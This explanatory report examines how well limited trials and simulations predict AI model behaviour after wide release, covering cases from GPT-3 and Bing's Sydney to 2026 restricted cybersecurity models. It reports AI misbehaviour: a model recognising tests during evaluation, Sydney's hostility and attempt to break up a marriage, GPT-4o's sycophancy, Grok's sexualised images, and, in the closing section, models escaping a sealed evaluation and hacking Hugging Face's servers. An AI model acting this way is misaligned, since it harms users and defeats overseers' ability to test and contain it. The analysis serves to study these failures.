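The replayed coding tasks were also less convincing than the replayed chats. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. The rate was 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Some of the difference between the models therefore seems real, although a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

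### Checks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI built the models, ran the simulation, defined misbehaviour and supplied the model that graded the replies. The researchers did register their forecasts publicly, and they published results that went against their own prediction. They also corrected an error that had favoured the simulation, in which they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of untrue statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. But outsiders can't regrade the conversations, because they are private. Using the same grader before and after release also hides some errors. If the grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast.

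The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), but left out that they failed to beat the assumption of no change.

Outsiders can use WildChat to run their own simulations, but they usually can't see the models' private reasoning, which the graders used to judge honesty. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for behaviours involving honesty was 3.1-fold without that reasoning and 2.5-fold with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

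Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, and that both methods may mostly be picking up ordinary mistakes. The comparison also covers only how models rank, so it can't confirm any forecast of how often a failure occurs in real use.

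OpenAI couldn't check its next set of forecasts, for GPT-5.5, either. It had changed the simulation too much since that model's launch to compare the forecasts fairly with the real rates, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5, the improved simulation produced rates that were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but not whether it can predict the behaviour of a model that nobody has used yet.

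## Launches that were preceded by a limited trial

Most developers that have widened access to a model could not replay millions of past conversations. Their best evidence about the public came from a limited trial with real people. Such a trial can leave a developer in one of four positions with respect to a fault that matters later:

- **Seen and heeded:** testers run into the fault and the developer acts on it.
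- **Seen and ignored:** the developer receives a warning and launches anyway.
- **Unmeasured:** the fault occurs during the trial, but the developer is measuring something else.
- **Absent:** the fault doesn't occur until the wider release.

A larger trial mainly helps reveal faults that don't appear in a small one. It does little for a developer that overlooks testers' complaints or measures the wrong thing. The best-known launches since 2020 include examples of all four, although some fit more than one description.

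### Warnings that OpenAI acted on

OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 through its API in June 2020, starting with a private beta. It had studied the risks of language models since before GPT-2 and worried most about influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread propaganda. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output.

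According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes. Some used the model to advertise dubious medical products, and others used it to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be less common.

OpenAI also tested its limit on text length by letting a small number of customers generate longer text. The limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short messages promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. It changed its rules and detection systems, and ended the waiting list once it was more confident that it could catch misuse.

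This is a good record for a trial, but it doesn't show how well the beta predicted the wider release. OpenAI didn't say how many users it had checked, or how much of the misuse came before the waiting list ended. It could also count only the people it caught. OpenAI had designed its early detection partly to find political propaganda, so it probably didn't miss propaganda simply because it wasn't looking for it, but a government might hide its activity better than someone selling fake medicine.

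OpenAI widened access to its image generator DALL·E 2 in steps in 2022. This was close to a staged rollout, though the company kept changing the filters around the model.

| Month in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list |
| July | Over a million people, as OpenAI introduced paid use |
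| September | Anyone who signed up, with over 1.5 million active users |

Early users of DALL·E 2 had created more than 3 million images by 18 May 2022. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its rules. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than about 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared.

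By September, users were making more than 2 million images a day. If they had downloaded or shared 2 million a day and the May rate still applied, OpenAI would have confirmed up to 300 violations a day. When OpenAI (2022) announced the end of the waiting list, it described stronger filters but gave no new rate. Michigan Public (2022) had reported in July that many researchers were watching how people would abuse the system as it expanded. Without a new rate, those researchers couldn't compare violations after the expansion with violations during the trial.

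The May figure also reflects OpenAI's restrictions on the trial. OpenAI had asked early users not to share realistic images containing faces. It relaxed this rule in June and called the first results encouraging, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. But OpenAI had gathered those results while the rule applied, so they were weak evidence about what people would do with faces. The Decoder also described the 0.05% as a share of all generated images, when it was a share of those that people had downloaded or shared.

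OpenAI had clearer success with social bias. Early users flagged biased images, and before inviting a million people OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the new images included people of diverse backgrounds. A small trial is well suited to finding this kind of fault because it appears in response to ordinary prompts, anyone can see it, and OpenAI had asked its testers to report it.

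### A complaint from India

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. It called the release a preview, but within two weeks it had given access to more than one million people in 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*.

Some trial users found that the chatbot could turn hostile. Information Age (2023) reported that it called one user "unreasonable and stubborn" for insisting, correctly, that the year was 2023. It told a researcher who had uncovered its instructions that he was a threat. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage.

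Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had also been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney outside the lab, in India, since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user there complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sydney became rude after the user compared it to a robot called Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen.

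Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found in the thread all the misbehaviour that the public saw in February. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, reports that another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied by asking whether the complaint was about Bing. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's web services, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", but he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

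A tester had complained in a thread more than two months before the public preview, and Microsoft did not act on the complaint. A tester's complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and nobody with the power to delay the launch seems to have read the thread.

A single post supports only limited conclusions. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine. Microsoft says its Indian tests used earlier models, so the complaint may not have concerned the same system. The complaint is also much easier to spot after the launch than it was among the other posts on a large company's forum. Matsakis accepts that executives can't read every post, but argues that they should have expected trouble because chatbots often misbehave when users provoke them. Microsoft's own Tay had done so in 2016. A few testers told to argue with Sydney could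 have checked the complaint in an afternoon.

### Why Microsoft limited turns

After a week of the preview, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that 71% of the feedback on its AI answers was a thumbs up. It also said that the chatbot could give repetitive or badly judged replies in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested that this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

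In another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the conversation.

A chatbot of this kind writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user has been provoking it for an hour, the conversation is already a quarrel, so a hostile reply fits better than it would have at the start. One hostile reply then makes another more likely. Clearing the conversation removes the quarrel, so the chatbot treats the user's sixth question the same way as the first.

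The daily cap therefore reduces exposure, while the session cap can also reduce the failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a hostile reply is one in 100,000 on each of the first 15 turns of a session and one in 100 on each turn after that. The daily cap allows someone to take 50 turns either in a single session or in ten sessions of five. The chance of getting at least one hostile reply is 30% in the single session and 0.05% across the ten shorter ones.

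Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each of the million people in the preview had held one conversation, about 10,000 conversations would have been that long, compared with about one in a trial of 100 conversations.

The session cap also stopped Microsoft from learning how the chatbot behaved in long conversations, so each increase was a small trial. Within a week Microsoft allowed six turns per session and 60 per day, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes its plan to raise the daily cap to 100. Because the new session limit added only one turn, Microsoft could compare replies on the sixth turn with those on the first five before allowing a seventh.

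### A test that measured approval

Microsoft's 71% approval rate showed very little about the hostile replies. Two years later, OpenAI relied on similar measures when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and was misled more seriously.

OpenAI tried the update in an A/B test with a small number of ChatGPT users, and the results looked good. It began the full rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports of the update, including a reply that endorsed someone's decision to stop taking medication.

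The trial missed the harm because of what OpenAI measured. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it looked at thumbs up and thumbs down, people's preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often enjoy flattery, so all of these can improve while the model becomes more harmful. A trial a hundred times larger would have measured approval more precisely but still missed the harm. The testers were a random sample of existing users, so a difference between them and the public probably doesn't explain the failure.

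At OpenAI's later estimate of 0.07%, a test group of 10,000 would include about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. They would be the people most at risk, but if the model agreed with their delusions, some may well have liked its answers, which might have raised the score.

OpenAI had also trained the model on the same kind of data it used to evaluate the model. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, which OpenAI believes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. A model trained this way can score well by being more useful or more agreeable, so OpenAI couldn't tell from a high approval rate in the test which had happened.

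The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some of whom were concerned about its tone. But they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too readily, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions but decided to trust the positive results. Although OpenAI overruled a warning, the case still belongs mainly with unmeasured faults, because the company had only a vague unease to weigh against several favourable numbers.

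The wide release exposed the model's flattery within two days, probably because many users described the strange replies in their own words, giving detail that counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't capture. OpenAI also said it was seeing people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in that kind of advice than in help with computer code.

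OpenAI promised to block a future launch if testers' impressions are unfavorable, even if the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an extra trial with volunteers. Volunteers are less representative of the public than a random sample, but they can report faults that nobody thought to measure. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its changes.

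### Searches that nobody had made

Google tested AI-written answers in its search engine for a year before launching them widely. People could opt in to the feature, then called Search Generative Experience, from 2023. In May 2024, Google renamed it AI Overviews and began showing it to everyone in the United States. That meant hundreds of millions of people, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. Users soon shared screenshots of absurd answers, including one that recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

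Google's *AI Overviews* describes how staff tested the feature before launch by trying to provoke bad answers, checking samples of typical searches and running it on a proportion of real search traffic. The tests missed the question "How many rocks should I eat?" because, Google says, practically nobody had asked it before screenshots of it spread. Almost the only web page that addressed it was a satirical article, which a maker of geological software had republished. The AI Overview linked to that page as if it were serious.

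After the launch, Google also saw new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Volunteers in a quiet trial had less reason to make such searches, because they hadn't yet seen other people's embarrassing screenshots of errors. Some of the worst screenshots were fake, so there were fewer bad answers than the public reaction suggested.

Google's explanation is only partly convincing. Even if nobody had asked about rocks, many other questions have only jokes as relevant pages, and sarcastic forum posts are common. Google could have searched for this kind of problem deliberately. After the launch, it limited the use of satire and user-written content and improved its detection of nonsensical queries. A trial may therefore lack a particular question but still include others that would reveal the same fault.

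Google made the feature appear less often before opening it to more people. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced an estimate that, shortly before the launch, AI answers appeared automatically on 14% of searches and could be opened with a button on another 28%. 9to5Google (2024) also reported that they had become less common since the trial began. Exposure therefore grew less than the number of users, and Google could drop the answers it trusted least, although the answers about glue and rocks still appeared.

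After the launch, Google found violations of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This figure counts each query once, however many people type it, and covers harmful or obscene content, not every wrong answer. Google gave no equivalent figure for the trial.

### Access cut after the harm

X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, restricted access only after the harm had happened. Users could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to alter a photograph, and Grok posted the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then sent Grok large numbers of requests to undress women and children.

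Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period and estimated about 3 million, including more than 23,000 images of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, according to a breakdown published by The Decoder. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

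X had offered the image tools free with daily limits, The Edge Singapore reported, but these didn't prevent the flood of images, since such limits can't stop many people from making a few each. Because Grok replied in public, every image also showed other users what they could ask for. A private trial would not have revealed this effect, even with the same model and the same people.

Public accounts of the episode mention no limited trial of the tool, but there had been an early warning. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies used to make such images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media. According to its headline, Grok would "Remove Her Clothes" in public on X. If xAI knew of the report and did nothing, it ignored that warning. In January 2026, Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation that includes whether X updated its risk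 assessment before making significant changes (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

On 8 January X restricted Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. The restriction also changed who could use the tools. eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* noted that X had subscribers' card details and so could identify anyone who misused the tools. Grok could still do for subscribers what it had previously done for everyone, and people could still make images without paying in the separate Grok app, according to Arab News' *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026).

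About a week later X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Storey's *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* quotes X's statement that the block applied to subscribers too. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the app and website still allowed sexual content. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok had continued to make sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. X could cut the number of users at once, but changing what Grok would do for them took longer and worked less well.

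### What launch histories leave out

Most of these launches became well known when something went wrong, so they can't show how often limited trials work. Suppose 30 models with one serious fault each go through trials. The trials reveal 25 of the faults, and the developers fix them without announcing it. The other five faults reach the public and make the news. Anyone who studied only the launches in the news would find that all five trials had failed, although the 30 trials together had caught 83% of the faults.

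Incident databases have this bias too. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records that restrictions came only after widespread harm. If xAI had found and fixed the problem in a private trial, the database would probably have no incident to record. GPT-2 is unusual because OpenAI documented its staged release in detail even though it found no strong evidence of misuse.

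Companies' own accounts tend to err the other way. OpenAI had good reason to describe the bias it reduced in DALL·E 2, while Microsoft had little reason to publicise the complaint about Sydney, which drew attention only after the launch, when Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, spotted the forum thread. Few people search old forums for warnings about a product that turned out well, so complaints that were not followed by problems stay hidden. This makes complaints look like better predictors of problems after launch than they are.

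Even a complete list of the warnings from limited trials would not always show which ones were right. When a developer heeds a warning and fixes the fault, nobody finds out how much harm the fault would have caused, so a false alarm that delays a launch can look just like a warning that prevented a disaster. The clearest evidence of whether a trial's warnings were right comes from cases where the developer ignored them.

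Comparing the rate of the same failure in the trial and the wide release would help, if the developer counted it the same way both times and reported what it had changed in between. None of the developers' accounts of these launches allows that comparison.

| Launch | Closest description | Figures from the trial | Figures from the wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 API | Seen and heeded | Hundreds of abusers stopped, not divided by stage | Included in the same total |
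| DALL·E 2 | Seen and heeded | Under 0.05% of downloaded or shared images flagged | No rate |
| Bing chatbot | Seen and ignored | No rate | 71% approval, but no rate of hostile replies |
| GPT-4o update | Unmeasured | Approval and usage, described only as positive | No rate |
| AI Overviews | Absent | No rate | Policy violations on under one in 7 million unique queries |
| Grok image tools | Possibly seen and ignored | No known trial | Outside estimates only |

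OpenAI said in March 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its 2026 study of GPT-5.4 gave rates from before and after release, but the pre-release rates came from replayed conversations rather than a limited trial.

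## Models restricted to vetted users in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave powerful new models to selected users before the public, mainly because the models had become good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Two of the restricted stages lasted only 13 days, but Anthropic was still vetting users of its least restricted models at the end of November.

### Claude Mythos Preview

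Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone undetected for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain important software to repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, and set aside up to $100 million of free use for them.

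On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the first group had included few members from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

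At least one group used a restricted model without permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had used Mythos since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of effects on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

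David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, if 5,000 people have access and each has an independent one in 5,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If the number of people grows fourfold, as the number of organisations did in June, the chance rises to 98%. However, the reported leak came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so a shorter list of partners might not have prevented it.

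### Access by nationality and by government approval

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A few days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had no other way to be sure of complying. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown.

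A developer can exclude only people it can identify, and Anthropic presumably couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass. Fable 5 was still offline two weeks later. By 21 August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again and had added it to its code-scanning product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

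OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June to roughly 20 customers, whom it didn't name and the Trump administration had approved. The Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that the administration had asked for the restriction. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an order providing for up to 30 days of voluntary government vetting before a release. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying out attacks, but that combining it with other tools might create risks the company hadn't foreseen. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July.

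### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in the autumn, share the same underlying model. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) describes how Fable passes requests about sensitive areas of cybersecurity and biology to Opus, a weaker Anthropic model. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards.

| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
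| Underlying model | Same | Same |
| Who could use it | Paying subscribers and API customers | Vetted organisations |
| Sensitive requests about hacking | Passed to a weaker model | Answered with fewer restrictions |

The two versions therefore have the same capability. Anthropic decided separately how many people could use the model and how much of that capability each group could access, so it could offer Fable widely without giving everyone the model's full hacking ability.

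The safeguards then have to work at the scale of the wide release. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure doesn't measure how often they failed. If the public held ten million sessions a day and one in 100,000 was an attempt to plan a real attack, there would be 100 attempts a day. Safeguards that missed one attempt in 100 would let one attacker a day get the model's help. At the reported rate, they could also interrupt up to 500,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them legitimate.

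A developer can't measure either of these error rates from vetted organisations' use of Mythos, because those organisations use the model without the safeguards. The developer would have to test Fable itself, preferably with people trying to get past its safeguards.

Anthropic has since divided access more finely. On 6 October it created three tiers for security professionals, who can also apply for looser safeguards on less powerful models. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable's safeguards let it offer the model to "all users", although Quick Online Tips notes that the free plan doesn't include it. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that the new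 safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's and block fewer requests unnecessarily. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector, according to its announcement, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that safety concerns had led to a pause a month earlier. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), described a release that started with a limited set of organisations and extended within days to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

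Security professionals can apply for more access through a programme called Daybreak. In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers, with a more advanced model for security work in the higher one (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, which serves people who test defences by attacking them. OpenAI says that "thousands" of professionals take part across Daybreak (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*).

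OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. If so, OpenAI gives its vetted users a more capable model than the public gets. Anthropic gives its vetted users Mythos, which is the same model as the public Fable but with fewer safeguards. A trial of Mythos can therefore show what Fable could do if its safeguards failed, while a trial of GPT-6 Cyber gives less direct evidence about Astra.

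Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and offered it first through its Fairwind Program. The program had more than 650 partners at the start of that month, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Partners had to restrict use of the model to their own security staff. *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* (BOL News) reported that Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards. Google gave no date for wider access but said that paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would come next, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026).

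Thirteen days later, Google announced that Argon was available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) reports that Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app on 18 November, seven weeks after announcing it.

| Model | First users | Length of restricted stage | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Never opened to the public | Its successors still required vetting |
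| Claude Fable 5 | Public | None, but offline for at least two weeks from 12 June | Succeeded by Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers | 13 days | Succeeded by GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | A few days, as planned | Succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Members of a programme with over 650 partners | 13 days | Replaced in the Gemini app |

### What defenders can teach a developer

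Defenders can check whether the flaws a model finds are real. Mythos Preview searched open-source software and reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic said that reviewers, most of them at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If the rest were similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be that serious.

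The figures also show that repair follows discovery slowly. The reviewers had checked 28% of the reports rated high or critical. If they did this in the eight weeks between 7 April and 2 June, checking the rest at the same pace would take about 20 more weeks. At that pace, they would have checked about 7% in 13 days. Somebody then has to write, test and install each repair, and Anthropic describes this work as the bottleneck.

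A developer learns much less about attackers from defenders. Many defenders imitate attacks for a living, and developers can use such tests to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, which is one of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' model of cyberattacks. But professional testers attack because an employer or client has asked them to, so their behaviour doesn't show how many criminals would use the model or how often they would attempt an attack. Vetting makes this problem worse because it is meant to exclude people who would misuse the model.

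Defenders may also use the model with fewer restrictions than the public. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google had relaxed Argon's restrictions for them. Their work could still help Google decide which requests a safeguard should block, but Google couldn't use it to measure how often the finished safeguard would fail.

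Anthropic's experience in June may be an example of how testing with vetted users can miss a bypass. It had tested Mythos Preview with vetted partners for two months before it released Fable 5. Within days of the release, officials believed they had learned of a bypass, though experts dispute whether it was dangerous. Partners who already had permission to use the model for security work had little reason to look for one.

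Short pilots can also end before a serious incident occurs. If a restricted release is large enough to produce one serious incident a month on average, and incidents occur at random, 13 days will pass without one about 65% of the time. An attacker who prefers to wait for the public launch also has to wait only 13 days.

### The dispute over restricting access

The main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time to repair software. Flynn calls this period an "adaptation window". Mozilla, for example, said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while Mozilla was still repairing them.

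But after developers use one model to repair their software, the next model can still find more flaws. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. Some of these may be in code that Mozilla wrote after April, but others were probably there when Mythos Preview searched. Developers may therefore need a new period of restricted access each time models get much better at hacking.

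Restriction also leaves most defenders without the best tools. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need them, when it was giving Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks because they may not keep up. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

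Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, objected to the June order. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, he said he had found no risk that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. He claimed that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. If he is right about Fable, the order kept a useful model from defenders, while attackers could get the same help elsewhere. His argument is weaker against restrictions on Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards.

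OpenAI accepted the administration's list of customers for Sol but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". OpenAI also vets customers for Daybreak, so it evidently objects to the government choosing who gets access rather than to restricted access itself. A government may know more about foreign attackers, but it can favour companies for political reasons. A developer can favour its best customers, and the people it excludes have little recourse.

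Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in April. Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its model is unusually powerful, but the flaws that outside reviewers confirmed are evidence that the model's ability was more than a marketing claim.

### How much time restriction buys

A restriction keeps a capability from attackers only until they can get it from someone else. If a developer restricts a model for R months and a comparable model without effective safeguards becomes available after L months, the restriction delays attackers' access by at most the smaller of R and L.

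On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. By 30 November, Anthropic had been giving its least restricted models, including Mythos, only to vetted users for nearly eight months. If the lower end of its estimate is right, other companies would catch up in early December, and keeping the restriction after that might achieve little.

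Anthropic's range is a forecast, and the company has an interest in how far ahead it appears. The range also covers rival companies in general, some of which will not release their models' weights, so the lag for open-weight models could be longer. GPT-2 is a rough precedent for the shorter end of the range, since several groups reported replicating it within six months of its announcement.

The lag also depends on the task. An open-weight model might be a year behind on hacking tasks in general but already good enough to find flaws in poorly maintained software. According to Stamos, there was no lag for whatever Fable let attackers do. The cost of finding flaws may not protect software for long either. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, according to TechCrunch. That is about $1,300 per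 potential flaw, and an attacker may need only one that works.

The estimates of repair time and lag suggest that a restriction of several months could help more than a two-week one. At the pace of the first eight weeks, reviewers would need about six and a half months to check the 6,202 reports from Mythos Preview, which is close to the lower end of Anthropic's range. More reviewers could shorten the work, but further searches would produce more reports to check. A few weeks may still be enough to repair the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used programs, if defenders can identify them.

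### Harm without public users

An autonomous system can cause harm during a developer's own tests, though the arguments for vetting assume that the main danger comes from people who misuse a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes the breach as one reason for the growing concern about models that go beyond what their users intended.

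The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI's 5.6 models took part in a series of unauthorised hacks over the summer.

The unreleased model had no public users, but many copies of it were running. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent here is a copy of a model that carries out a task through many steps on its own.

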